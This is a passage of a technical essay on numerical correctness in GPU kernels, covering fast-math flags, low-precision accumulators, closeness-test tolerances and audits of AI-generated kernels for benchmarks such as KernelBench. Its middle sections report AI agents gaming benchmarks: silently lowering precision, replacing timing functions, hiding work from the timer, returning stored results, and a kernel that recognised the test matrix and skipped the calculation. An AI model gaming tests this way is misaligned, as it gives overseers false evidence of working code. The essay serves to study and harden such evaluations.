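Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024), in *Testing GPU Numerics*, measured how often two compilers produce different results for the same program. They used the generator Varity to write random inputs and thousands of short random kernels with arithmetic, loops, conditions and calls to mathematical functions. They ran each kernel on an NVIDIA V100 and an AMD MI250X at five optimisation levels and compared the printed results, for a total of 652,600 runs.

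The strongest level added fast-math. On AMD, the researchers could not use plain `-ffast-math` because it assumes that NaNs and infinities never occur, which caused errors in tests that produced them. On the advice of AMD's developers, they used a milder option. The table shows the number of disagreements, and its middle column covers kernels that AMD's HIPIFY tool had translated from CUDA.

| Optimisation level | FP64 | FP64, translated by HIPIFY | FP32 |
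|---|---|---|---|
| O0 (none) | 440 | 494 | 45 |
| O1 | 489 | 549 | 86 |
| O2 | 489 | 549 | 90 |
| O3 | 489 | 549 | 90 |
| O3 with fast-math | 519 | 575 | 13,877 |

Zahid and colleagues compared 15,760 pairs of FP32 results at each of five optimisation levels. The disagreement rate was about 0.3% without optimisation and 88% with fast-math. They report an overall rate of 9% because they divide the number of disagreements by the number of runs on both GPUs at all five levels. For FP64, fast-math added only 30 disagreements to the 489 at O3. This fits NVIDIA's documentation, since almost everything that `--use_fast_math` changes concerns FP32.

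In 85% of the disagreements under fast-math, the two results were of different kinds, such as a NaN and a number, or an infinity and a zero, rather than two slightly different numbers. In the largest group, 5,369 cases, one compiler returned zero and the other a nonzero number. The same compiler returned zero in 5,208 of these. The researchers don't explain this pattern, but it would be expected if only that compiler flushed subnormals. The figures exclude pairs that differed only in the sign of a zero or an infinity, which the flags can also affect.

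The cases the researchers analysed in detail arose without fast-math. One kernel divided by ceil(1.5955 × 10⁻¹²⁵), which should equal 1. The AMD code computed it as 1, but the NVIDIA code computed it as 0 and then divided by zero, so NVIDIA's final result was infinite, whereas AMD's was about 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰⁶. In another kernel, both GPUs returned −∞ without optimisation. With any optimisation, the AMD result became NaN while NVIDIA's remained −∞. The researchers attribute this to reordered or deleted intermediate steps but did not identify the exact change.

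These rates are weak evidence of how ordinary kernels behave, because random programs may not resemble real ones and the published examples use extreme inputs such as 10³⁰⁵ and 10⁻³¹⁶. The two compilers' fast-math options are also not equivalent.

### Deviations that improve accuracy

A disagreement between two compilations doesn't show which result is more accurate. Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *BMOA*, therefore compared every output with both the output of a strict compilation and a 90-digit calculation. They compiled six small C kernels with two versions of Clang on an ARM processor and tested nine combinations of kernel and input, chosen to be numerically difficult.

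The two Clang versions gave identical results. Changing the settings altered the output from its paired baseline in 20 of 63 cases, moving it closer to the exact answer in 16 and further away in four. Full fast-math improved seven results and worsened two. In one sum with terms of very different sizes, the exact answer was 1,952. The strict version returned 61 and the reassociated version returned 992, so a tolerance check against the strict version would have rejected the more accurate result.

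The settings for finite values, signed zeros and reciprocals changed nothing in any of the cases. Jiang and colleagues caution against generalising from this. Their inputs included large ranges, near-cancellations and divisors near zero, but they don't list any NaNs or infinities. Finite inputs can leave the no-NaN promise untested, even when an expert designs them to be difficult.

### When the flags are reasonable

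For many programs, the assumptions behind these flags are true and the speedup is worthwhile. A compiler can split a sum across vector lanes only if it may reassociate, and many of GCC's reassociations also require permission to assume finite values and ignore the sign of zero. Fast-math also speeds up complex multiplication. Under the C standard, the compiled code has to check whether both parts of a result are NaN and, if so, whether the result should have been infinite. Fast-math removes this check and leaves only the textbook formula.

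Zahid and colleagues reproduce timings for BT, a program from a standard scientific benchmark suite. With nvcc, full optimisation with fast-math reduced the running time from 0.104 to 0.052 seconds and raised the maximum relative error from 7.0 × 10⁻¹³ to 9.7 × 10⁻¹³. With Clang on a CPU, the time fell from 0.349 to 0.059 seconds and the error rose from 8.3 × 10⁻¹³ to 3.5 × 10⁻¹². Few users would object to errors of that size. The fast-math flags account for only part of the speedup, because the baseline was unoptimised code.

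Some flags in the group don't change numerical results. `-fno-math-errno` lets the compiler assume that the program doesn't read the error codes of mathematical functions, so it can use the processor's square-root instruction without a fallback. `-fno-trapping-math` lets it assume that no operation will interrupt the program, so it can move a division out of a loop. A programmer can use both and still keep NaNs, infinities and signed zeros.

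Programmers can check the promise of finite values if they know the range of the inputs. Monniaux describes control software for cars and aircraft, in which most variables represent physical quantities with known limits. Engineers can give these limits to Astrée, which analyses source code and computes bounds for every variable and intermediate result. If the bounds exclude overflow and invalid operations, no NaN or infinity can occur. Engineers have used Astrée on aircraft flight-control software.

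Checking only the inputs is not enough, because finite inputs can still lead to overflow during the computation. On a CPU, a test run can catch this by having the processor stop the program at the first overflow or invalid operation. Zahid and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs can neither stop the program this way nor record that these events occurred, so a GPU program has to check the values itself. That check must be protected from the fast-math flags, for example by putting it in a file compiled without them or by examining each number's bits as an integer.

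### Why random inputs don't test the promise

KernelBench's standard normal inputs contain no NaNs or infinities, and they practically never contain an FP32 subnormal, because the probability of drawing one is about 10⁻³⁸. On these inputs, a kernel compiled with the no-NaN flag normally behaves the same as one compiled without it. Some references, such as masked attention, create infinities internally, but the inputs rarely include a row in which every token is masked.

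Ordinary data can, however, produce negative zeros. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0, and multiplying that 0 by a negative weight gives −0. The random inputs can therefore reach cases where the compiler's permission to ignore the sign of zero affects the result, but the closeness test treats 0 and −0 as equal.

Adding a NaN to the inputs would not be enough to fix KernelBench's test, because no kernel can pass once the reference output contains a NaN.

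## Lower-precision arithmetic and growing error

Fast-math flags relax the rules of arithmetic but mostly keep the number format. A kernel can often gain more speed by changing the format. For example, it can round FP32 inputs to fewer bits, multiply them on a tensor core and convert the result back to FP32, the required data type. Whether the output passes the closeness test depends on which values lose bits, how many terms the kernel adds and whether those terms cancel.

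### Inputs, products and accumulators

A matrix multiplication involves choosing a format for the inputs, one for the products and one for the accumulator, the running total to which the kernel adds each product. *Beyond atol and rtol* calls a written list of these choices a "precision plan". The plan specifies every format the kernel may round to, but not the order of the additions.

Tensor cores multiply FP16, TF32 and BF16 numbers without rounding, because the products fit into FP32's 24 significant bits. FP16 and TF32 numbers have 11 significant bits each, so a product of two needs at most 22, and a product of two BF16 numbers needs at most 16. But a kernel that uses ordinary FP16 instructions rounds every product to 11 bits. The last column of the table shows the result when a kernel multiplies 4,096 pairs of ones and adds the products one after another.

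| Scheme | Inputs | Products | Accumulator | Sum of 4,096 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 4,096 |
| TF32 | TF32 | Exact | FP32 | 4,096 |
| BF16 with FP32 total | BF16 | Exact | FP32 | 4,096 |
| FP16 throughout | FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 2,048 |
| BF16 throughout | BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 256 |

A kernel rounds each input only once, but it rounds the accumulator after every addition. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers also widen as the total grows. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, both the sum and the error from rounding the inputs to 11 bits grow with the square root of the number of terms, so this error stays at about 0.03% of a typical sum. With an 11-bit accumulator, the typical error rises from about 0.1% of a typical sum for 64 terms to about 0.9% for 4,096.

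Input errors can also build up if many terms share the same rounded value. *Beyond atol and rtol* gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by 1 + 3·2⁻⁹, or about 1.0059, and adding the results. BF16 rounds this factor up by 2⁻⁹ to about 1.0078, and the same error enters the sum 4,096 times. The result is therefore 4,128 instead of 4,120, even if the additions are exact. A model that assumes the 4,096 errors are independent would bound the total error at 1.42, but the actual error is 8, which is still within KernelBench's BF16 tolerance of about 41.

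### Why matrix units reward fewer bits

A simple hardware multiplier combines every bit of one significand with every bit of the other. That is 576 pairs of bits for two FP32 numbers, 121 for two FP16 or TF32 numbers and 64 for two BF16 numbers. Designers can therefore fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same chip area. FP16 and BF16 numbers also take half the memory of FP32 numbers, which speeds up kernels that spend most of their time moving data. TF32 saves no memory because its values are stored as FP32 outside the tensor core.

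According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.set_float32_matmul_precision*, BF16 multiply-adds are typically more than ten times as fast as FP32 ones. In a matrix multiplication reported in an older version of the PyTorch manual, TF32 was about seven times as fast as FP32, and its error relative to FP64 was about a hundred times as large.

Splitting FP32 numbers into BF16 numbers gains some of this speed while losing fewer bits. An FP32 number can be written exactly as the sum of three BF16 numbers, each holding eight of its 24 significant bits. The product of two FP32 numbers is then a sum of nine BF16 products. PyTorch's "high" setting uses either TF32 or a method that preserves about 16 significant bits by keeping only the three largest of these products. Three BF16 multiplications and two additions still take less time than one FP32 multiplication.

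### Totals that stop growing or overflow

FP16 numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, just as 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 in BF16. The sum stays at 2,048 however many more 1s are added one at a time, which is called stagnation. In FP32, this happens only once the sum reaches 16,777,216.

A BF16 total can also stop growing when the terms are unequal. If a kernel adds random numbers between 0 and 1 in sequence, the total stops at 256, because each new term is then less than half the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. For 4,096 such terms the correct sum is about 2,048, so the error exceeds any reasonable tolerance.

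A BF16 accumulator is harder to detect in a parallel kernel. Suppose 32 threads each add 128 ones in BF16 and the kernel then adds the 32 subtotals. BF16 can represent every intermediate result exactly, so the kernel returns the correct total of 4,096. An engineer who checks the accumulator's format by adding ones may therefore find nothing wrong.

A low-precision total can also pass on ordinary inputs and fail completely on larger ones. Root-mean-square normalisation, a common step in language models, divides each element of a row by the square root of the row's mean square. Suppose a kernel adds the squares of a 1,024-element row in FP16:

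- On standard normal inputs, the squares add up to about 1,024. Rounding makes a sequential FP16 total about 1% too low, so the outputs are about 0.5% too large. KernelBench's FP16 tolerance allows 1% of each output plus 0.01, and the kernel passes.
- If every element is 8, the squares add up to 65,536. This exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504, so the total becomes infinite. The kernel divides 8 by infinity and returns 0 for every element instead of 1.

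An FP32 accumulator avoids both overflow and stagnation. A BF16 accumulator would not overflow here, because BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32, but it would stagnate much earlier than an FP16 one.

Even the reference may round intermediate totals to 16 bits. PyTorch normally accumulates FP16 and BF16 matrix products in FP32, but it lets some GPUs round a few intermediate sums to the lower precision for speed. Suppose a kernel splits an FP16 dot product into two segments whose sums are 70,000 and −20,000. The answer, 50,000, fits in FP16, but if the kernel stores the first subtotal in FP16, that subtotal becomes infinite and so does the final result. PyTorch warns of such infinities and provides a switch to prevent the intermediate rounding. One of its attention implementations now converts FP16 and BF16 inputs to FP32 by default, because low-precision intermediate values could accumulate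 significant errors.

Even FP32 accumulators on matrix hardware can bias a sum if the hardware cuts off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest number. When the terms are all positive, the errors all have the same sign, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of additions, not its square root. *Beyond atol and rtol* measured such a bias towards zero in Triton's matrix multiplication on an A100 and on a newer NVIDIA GPU. PyTorch reports a downward bias for TF32 on AMD's MI300 but describes NVIDIA's TF32 as rounding to nearest. Its description of NVIDIA's TF32 is hard to reconcile with the measurements unless NVIDIA's hardware treats TF32 differently from other formats.

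### A 4,096-term dot product in TF32

The signs of the inputs alone can determine whether a closeness test detects a downgrade to TF32. Suppose a task requires an FP32 dot product of two 4,096-element vectors, and a kernel rounds the elements to TF32 before multiplying them. The test uses KernelBench's FP32 tolerances of atol = rtol = 10⁻⁴.

If the elements are uniform between 0 and 1, the calculation goes as follows:

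1. The average product is 1/4, so the sum is close to 1,024 and the allowance is 10⁻⁴ × (1 + 1,024), or about 0.10.
2. TF32 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2⁻¹¹ apart, and smaller numbers are closer together. Rounding to nearest changes an element by about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ on average (root mean square).
3. Both factors of a product carry such an error, which gives the product a typical error of about 8.7 × 10⁻⁵.
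4. Errors of random sign grow with the square root of the number of terms. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so the sum is typically off by about 0.0056.

The error is only about a twentieth of the allowance, so the kernel passes easily.

If the elements are uniform between −1 and 1, the rounding errors have the same typical size, because they depend only on the magnitudes of the elements. But positive and negative products largely cancel, so a typical sum is only about 21. This lowers the allowance to about 0.002, which the same error exceeds.

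| Inputs | Typical sum | Allowance | Typical TF32 error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1) | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.0056 | Passes |
| Uniform on [−1, 1) | 21 | 0.002 | 0.0056 | Fails |

In a large matrix product with inputs of both signs, about three-quarters of the output elements would be outside the tolerance. With positive inputs, even BF16 would come close to passing. Its rounding errors are eight times as large, so a typical error would be about 0.045, but only about 2% of the elements would exceed the tolerance.

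Whether a TF32 kernel passes the test also depends on how it shortens its inputs. According to PyTorch, TF32 tensor cores read only the first ten bits of the mantissa (the stored part of the significand). If a kernel passes in unrounded FP32 values and the hardware ignores the remaining bits, every positive input becomes slightly too small. The errors no longer cancel, and the sum of positive products is too low by about 0.67, more than six times the allowance.

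### How often AI agents lower the precision

AI agents under pressure to produce fast kernels lower the precision. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models. The researchers ran several agents on each task, instructed them to make the reference code as fast as possible, and let later agents build on earlier solutions. Automatic checks during execution and a language model that inspected the source code flagged 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploiting the evaluation.

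| Most common exploits | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision and converting back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work where the timer doesn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored result | 67 | 1.6% |

Lin and colleagues give the example of a precision downgrade in which an agent computes an FP32 task in FP16 and then converts the result to FP32. The 6.4% may understate how readily agents do this, because only 79 of the 235 tasks mainly use FP32. If the agents submitted equally often for every task and downgraded only FP32 tasks, they downgraded about 19% of their submissions for those tasks.

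Lin and colleagues accept that some tasks don't need all 32 bits. They don't count computing in a lower precision as an exploit if the kernel's input and output types match the task and it meets a tight tolerance. For FP32 and BF16 tasks, they ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs to find the absolute tolerance it needed, then added a 25% margin. The share of flagged submissions therefore depends on these tolerances, and a benchmark with looser ones would accept some of the flagged kernels.

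Human programmers make similar changes, usually without trying to exploit a test. *Beyond atol and rtol* replayed past errors in Liger-Kernel, the library of hand-written kernels. In one, a kernel that combines a matrix multiplication with a loss function kept the product in the low precision of its inputs. In another, a layer-normalisation kernel stored each row's mean and the reciprocal of its standard deviation in the input format instead of FP32. Liger-Kernel's own tests missed both errors.

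Those tests are also getting looser. *Beyond atol and rtol* searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a program for serving language models, set atol and rtol to 0.5, so an output of 100 could be off by about 50. A BF16 test in Liger-Kernel used an absolute tolerance of 10,000. Tests this loose can't detect most changes in precision, though some of these tolerances may be necessary for very large outputs.

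### A faster baseline and four sets of inputs

Lower precision affects benchmark scores as well as accuracy. KernelBench measures speedups relative to PyTorch, which by default multiplies FP32 matrices in full precision. A generated kernel that uses TF32 can therefore look much faster simply because it computes with fewer bits.

*KernelBench-Verified*, published by researchers at Meta and Stanford in July 2026, changes two parts of the evaluation. It measures speed against PyTorch with TF32 switched on for matrix multiplication, and it tests each kernel on four versions of the inputs: the original values and the same values multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The language models don't see these versions when writing their kernels. With both changes, the average speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

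| Tasks | Original evaluation | TF32 baseline only | New inputs only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.43 | – | – | 0.88 |
| Level 1 (single operations) | 1.37 | – | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Level 2 (chains of operations) | 1.67 | 0.88 | – | 0.85 |

At Level 2, almost the entire drop came from the faster baseline, which lowers the measured speedup of every kernel compared with it, including kernels that compute faithfully in FP32. The drop therefore doesn't show that about half of the speedup came from kernels that silently used TF32. *KernelBench-Verified* doesn't report how many of the generated kernels used TF32, so its figures can't establish how common the downgrade is.

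The new inputs mainly exposed kernels that relied on the sign of the data. The tested version of KernelBench often draws inputs uniformly from 0 to 1, and one of its tasks applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for this task that recognised the shape of the test matrix and returned the matrix without any calculation. The kernel had a reported 374-fold speedup but failed on negative inputs.

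These inputs are much less effective at exposing a precision downgrade in a plain matrix multiplication. If both matrices contain only positive numbers, multiplying both by 3, 0.01 or −1 leaves every product positive, so the terms never cancel. Rounding two numbers to TF32 changes their product by less than 0.098%, and the same bound applies to a sum of positive products, however many terms it has. *KernelBench-Verified* uses a tolerance of 10⁻³ (0.1%) for FP32, ten times that of KernelBench, so the downgraded kernel will pass unless its accumulator adds a large error. Using inputs of both signs would be a simple fix.

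The looser tolerance is meant to accept valid kernels that add in a different order. The errors of such kernels can approach 6 × 10⁻⁴ after several chained operations, according to an estimate in an appendix. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the share of single-operation tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved fell from 95% to 71%, and that of Kimi K2.6 from 96% to 72%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 83%. But TF32 kernels can produce errors of the same size, so we can't tell how many of the failed kernels were valid FP32 kernels without checking their arithmetic.

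Some errors did grow when the input values were scaled up or down. One GPT-5.5 kernel for group normalisation, which is similar to layer normalisation, used the one-pass variance formula described above. Its error was below 10⁻⁴ on the original inputs, but rose to 0.236 when the values were three times as large and to 0.089 when they were a hundredth as large. *KernelBench-Verified* attributes the error on the larger inputs to cancellation and the error on the smaller inputs to division by a very small variance.

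### Tests without NaN or infinity

Before testing a kernel, *KernelBench-Verified* runs the reference on each set of inputs and drops any set whose output contains a NaN or an infinity. This removed only 2 of 1,000 combinations of task and inputs, but it also means the benchmark never checks whether a kernel reproduces a non-finite output.

One of the dropped combinations was a cumulative product, in which each output is the product of all inputs up to that point. On inputs between 0 and 1, the product soon becomes too small for FP32 and rounds to zero. GPT-5.5 used this to write a kernel that fills the output with zeros in advance and stops multiplying once the product reaches zero. The kernel was 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch and passed all the remaining input sets.

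The kernel's output is numerically correct for finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero, but two language models that judged the code called it an exploit. The output differs from that of sequential multiplication in exactly the cases that a closeness test doesn't cover. If a NaN or an infinity follows the zero, the correct output becomes NaN but the kernel's stays at zero. With negative inputs, the correct zeros alternate between +0 and −0, but the zeros that the kernel fills in are all +0.

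The two models judged all 453 kernels that passed the tests and ran faster than the baseline. Both flagged the same six as suspected exploits, but the researchers read the code and considered two of those kernels legitimate. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly because they treated NaN and other special cases differently from PyTorch. For example, one maximum function ignores NaN where PyTorch's would return it. The researchers call these "arguable correctness issues" but don't count them as exploits.

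### Is TF32 a breach of the task?

*KernelBench-Verified* treats TF32 as ordinary practice. It argues that a fair baseline should use TF32 because neural networks lose negligible accuracy with it during inference and a programmer can enable it with one line of code. PyTorch's current advice partly supports this. It recommends TF32 for matrix multiplication if a network doesn't need full FP32 precision, and notes that most neural networks converge the same way with either format.

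*Beyond atol and rtol* takes the stricter position that a kernel is incorrect if it rounds anywhere the precision plan doesn't allow, even if its output is close. Lin and colleagues also classify an undeclared precision downgrade as an exploit, but their rule is less strict because it exempts kernels that meet a tight tolerance.

PyTorch added TF32 in version 1.7 and turned it on by default for all FP32 matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's then-new Ampere GPUs. Users complained that the same program gave different results on different GPUs and that multiplying by an identity matrix changed the data. In one example, multiplying the 1 × 1 matrices containing 1.0 and 1.0001 returned 1. TF32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so 1.0001 was rounded to 1. This result would pass KernelBench's FP32 test, which allows an error of 0.0002.

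TF32 made some programs significantly less accurate, including ones whose results must obey conservation laws or geometric symmetries. One user reported that it "pretty much always" broke their matrix decompositions. NVIDIA switched TF32 off in its own code for StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator. PyTorch's developers first loosened the tolerances in some of their tests to accommodate TF32. They later turned it off by default for matrix multiplication, mainly so that users would know which arithmetic their programs used. They left it on for convolutions, where it had caused few complaints, if any.

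The current defaults still differ between operations and between programming tools.

| Software | Operation on FP32 inputs | Default arithmetic on recent NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (June 2026) | Matrix multiplication | FP32 |
| PyTorch (June 2026) | Convolution | TF32 |
| Triton (December 2025) | Matrix multiplication within a kernel | TF32 |

Triton's documentation lists full FP32 as an option that programmers have to request. A person or language model that translates an FP32 matrix multiplication from PyTorch into Triton in the most obvious way can therefore lower the precision by accident. An evaluator can't conclude from TF32 alone that the model was trying to exploit the benchmark.

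Stating the required precision in the task would resolve much of the dispute. A KernelBench task specifies FP32 tensors and provides PyTorch code, but neither determines the internal arithmetic. If PyTorch's default settings count as part of the task, a kernel may use TF32 for convolutions but not for matrix multiplications. If the task requires FP32 arithmetic, the evaluator should reject TF32 kernels and measure the baseline in FP32. If the task permits TF32, both the kernel and the baseline should be free to use it, because comparing a TF32 kernel with an FP32 baseline is misleading.

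*KernelBench-Verified* also reports an experiment in which GPT-5.5's kernels and PyTorch both used BF16. The kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the Level 2 tasks. This speedup came from better code, not from a difference in the stated precision. Matrix multiplication takes less time in BF16, so combining the other operations into one kernel saves a larger share of the total time.

A stated precision also makes it possible to derive a tolerance from the formats. *Beyond atol and rtol* describes a proposal by developers at AMD to set the relative tolerance to

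rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K · u_acc)

where u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the computation, the output and the accumulator, K is the number of terms, and f is a safety factor. For 4,096 terms and f = 1, an FP32 accumulator contributes only 0.02%, so a TF32 computation, at 0.05%, would determine the tolerance. An FP16 accumulator contributes 200%, enough for an output of zero to pass. The formula is based on the worst case, which is far larger than the typical error, so a task that allows FP16 totals would need a different kind of test.

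## What audits found in accepted AI-generated kernels

An ordinary comparison in a kernel's source code can lose a NaN, even if the kernel keeps every bit of precision and its compiler follows IEEE 754 exactly. A closeness test on finite inputs won't reveal this. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 AI-written kernels that an earlier pipeline had accepted. About a third returned finite numbers where the reference returned NaN or infinity.

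### How source code loses a NaN

A programmer can write ReLU in several ways that agree on all ordinary numbers.

| Code for ReLU | x = 3 | x = −2 | x = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > 0 ? x : 0` | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `fmaxf(x, 0)` in CUDA | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `x < 0 ? 0 : x` | 3 | 0 | NaN |
| PyTorch's `relu` | 3 | 0 | NaN |

As in the minimum expressions above, a NaN makes the comparison false, so the first version returns the value after the colon, which is 0. CUDA's `fmaxf` ignores the NaN and also returns 0. The third version matches PyTorch only because x comes after the colon. Triton's maximum function can propagate NaNs, but this option is off by default.

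NaNs also disappear when a kernel limits its values to a range using `fminf(fmaxf(x, -1), 1)`, which turns a NaN into −1. Infinities can disappear too. Some kernels that search for the largest number in a row start from a large negative number, such as −10⁹, instead of −∞. If every element of the row is −∞, the kernel returns that starting number.

### The audited kernels

Shah and Shrestha, two engineers at E3A Healthcare, took their kernels from KernelGYM, a public system for training language models to write kernels. Its data include 8,920 examples, each ending in a Triton kernel that replaces a piece of PyTorch code. Shah and Shrestha selected the 3,134 kernels that perform matrix multiplication, attention, softmax, running totals, normalisation, convolution, and reductions such as sums and maxima.

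Shah and Shrestha then removed 164 kernels without a recorded speedup, 51 without floating-point inputs and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, which left 2,638. The data have no column for correctness, so they treated a recorded speedup as evidence that the original pipeline had accepted the kernel.

Their verifier has twelve checks, which follow Veit's contract taxonomy but number the contracts differently. Two did not apply because these kernels compute no gradients and come without data on hardware resource use. The other ten compare each kernel with the original PyTorch code, which always computes in FP32. If the PyTorch code fails on an input, the verifier doesn't count that input against the kernel.

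### Four of the checks, step by step

The check for non-finite values works as follows:

1. It places NaNs and positive and negative infinities at known positions in the input.
2. It runs the reference and the kernel on this input.
3. It labels each output element as NaN, +∞, −∞ or finite.
4. It rejects the kernel if any label differs from the reference's.

For the input (2, NaN, −∞, 3), PyTorch's ReLU returns (2, NaN, 0, 3). A kernel that uses `fmaxf` returns (2, 0, 0, 3) and fails at the second position. Turning −∞ into 0 is correct because the reference does the same. The check needs no tolerance because it compares only the positions and signs of non-finite values.

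The check for nondeterminism also uses no tolerance. It runs the kernel five times on the same input and compares the outputs byte by byte, so it can't reject a deterministic kernel. It can still miss a nondeterministic one. If a kernel returns different bits in one run out of 20, all five runs will agree about 77% of the time. With the 100 runs that Veit proposes, that chance falls to 0.6%.

The check for reordered sums does need a tolerance, which Shah and Shrestha derive from the number of terms N:

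atol ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format, and the scale adjusts for the size of the values. For 4,096 FP32 terms, the formula allows an error of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ times the scale. It uses a square root because rounding errors are expected to partly cancel. In the worst case, a sequential sum could be off by eight times the allowance. On a test operation, a correct kernel's error was about a hundredth of the allowance, while a wrong kernel's was 76 times as large as the allowance.

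The fourth check gives the kernel FP16 inputs and tests whether it keeps its running total in FP32. When Shah and Shrestha deliberately used an FP16 total, the error reached 3.5% at 2,048 terms, above the check's 2% threshold. A kernel that keeps its total in FP16 can therefore still pass if its sums are short.

In a test before the audit, the verifier rejected 19 deliberately broken kernels, including one that cached an old answer and one that replaced an infinity with a finite value.

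### The results

Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check. The table gives each check's failure rate as a share of the kernels it applied to.

| What the check requires | Kernels that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same non-finite positions as the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied inputs, such as zeros, 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct results for other tensor shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
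| An FP32 running total for FP16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Sums within the √N rounding bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Correct results in FP32, FP16 and BF16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Same treatment of subnormals as the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
| Correct sums on inputs designed to expose a bad order | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical bits in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

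Shah and Shrestha emphasise a smaller group of 1,043 kernels (39.5%) whose failures don't depend on any tolerance. It includes the 868 kernels with wrong non-finite positions, the 126 nondeterministic ones, 25 that reused the memory of an earlier output, 16 that caused a GPU error and 62 that did not run. Some kernels failed in more than one way.

Without the check for non-finite values (NaN and infinity), only 229 kernels (8.7%) remain in this group, so the 39.5% figure mainly reflects that check. The broader rate depends less on it, falling from 62.1% to 42.9% when the check is removed.

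The smaller group excludes the subnormal check, even though it is also tolerance-free, because many production kernels deliberately flush subnormals to zero. Including it would raise the figure from 39.5% to 43.7%.

Triton multiplies FP32 matrices in TF32 by default, so some kernels might fail only because of a precision setting that many engineers consider acceptable. That default doesn't explain the overall result, because 61.9% of the kernels without matrix multiplication also had a violation.

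Tolerance-free failures were most common among reductions, at 59.1%, compared with between 25% and 35% for each of the other groups. A likely reason is that reductions include maxima and minima, which ignore NaN in Triton unless the author requests otherwise.

### Disagreement with KernelBench's test

Shah and Shrestha also ran KernelBench's original test on the same kernels, with five random inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻². Their counts give the four cells of the table.

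| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's test accepts | 985 | 1,487 |
| KernelBench's test rejects | 14 | 152 |

KernelBench's test accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and 958 of these had a failure that did not depend on any tolerance. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold, to the later FP32 value of 10⁻⁴, reduced the 1,487 disagreements by only 15%, to 1,263.

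A test that is stricter than KernelBench's in every respect rejects everything KernelBench's rejects and more, so all disagreements between the two go one way. The auditors argue the opposite, that a merely stricter test would disagree in both directions, and wrongly conclude that the imbalance of 1,487 to 14 must reveal a systematic blind spot. The 958 kernels with tolerance-free failures are better evidence of one, because tightening the tolerance would never make KernelBench's test check for NaNs or compare two runs.

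### Testing the finding

To check that their verifier doesn't simply reject almost everything, Shah and Shrestha ran seven of their own kernels through the same ten checks. All seven passed every check that applied. Good kernels can therefore pass, but seven are too few to give a good estimate of how often the verifier rejects one by mistake. A verifier that wrongly rejected a third of all good kernels would still pass all seven about 6% of the time. Shah and Shrestha had also used six of the seven to set the tolerances, although this doesn't affect the tolerance-free checks.

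One of the seven kernels originally failed the check for other shapes because it didn't verify that two inputs had matching sizes. The missing test was then added to both the kernel and the reference. The reference now also rejects mismatched inputs, so the shape check no longer applies to that kernel. In the end, the check applied to only one of the seven.

The auditors had written their own version of KernelBench's test, so they compared it with KernelBench's actual code on 1,030 kernels. The two versions gave the same result on 98.5% of them. Of the 15 disagreements, the auditors' version was stricter in seven and more lenient in eight. This makes the KernelBench row counts in the table credible, but it doesn't show that the verifier's rejections are correct.

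Checking individual cases by hand addresses that question more directly. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 kernels that KernelBench's test had accepted and the verifier had rejected:

- 16 were broken. One matrix multiplication returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result. This also explained its fourfold speedup. A normalisation kernel returned NaN for inputs of 10⁶, although their squares are far below FP32's maximum.
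- 8 had real errors that some tolerances would allow.
- 7 were outside the scope of the audit.

The researchers chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, not at random, so the proportions don't give an error rate for all 1,487. But because seven were out of scope, the 1,487 may well include some kernels that aren't faulty. The researchers also judged their own verifier's decisions, and an outside reviewer might have classified some cases differently.

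A recorded speedup is weak evidence that a kernel was found correct. One of the 31 hand-checked kernels had a recorded speedup of 36, even though its operation took no floating-point input that the verifier could test. More importantly, 166 of the 2,638 "accepted" kernels failed KernelBench's original test, which is loose. Either the first pipeline used an even weaker test or it sometimes recorded speedups without requiring correct output. Claims about what KernelBench's test misses are safest when based on the 2,472 kernels that passed when Shah and Shrestha ran it, of which the verifier rejected 60%.

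The results don't depend on one version of PyTorch, since 68.6% of a sample of 245 kernels had a violation on an older version.

### Nobody asked for NaN support

The most serious objection is that the 868 kernels that failed on non-finite values may never have been meant to support NaN, since neither the tasks nor the original tests mention it.

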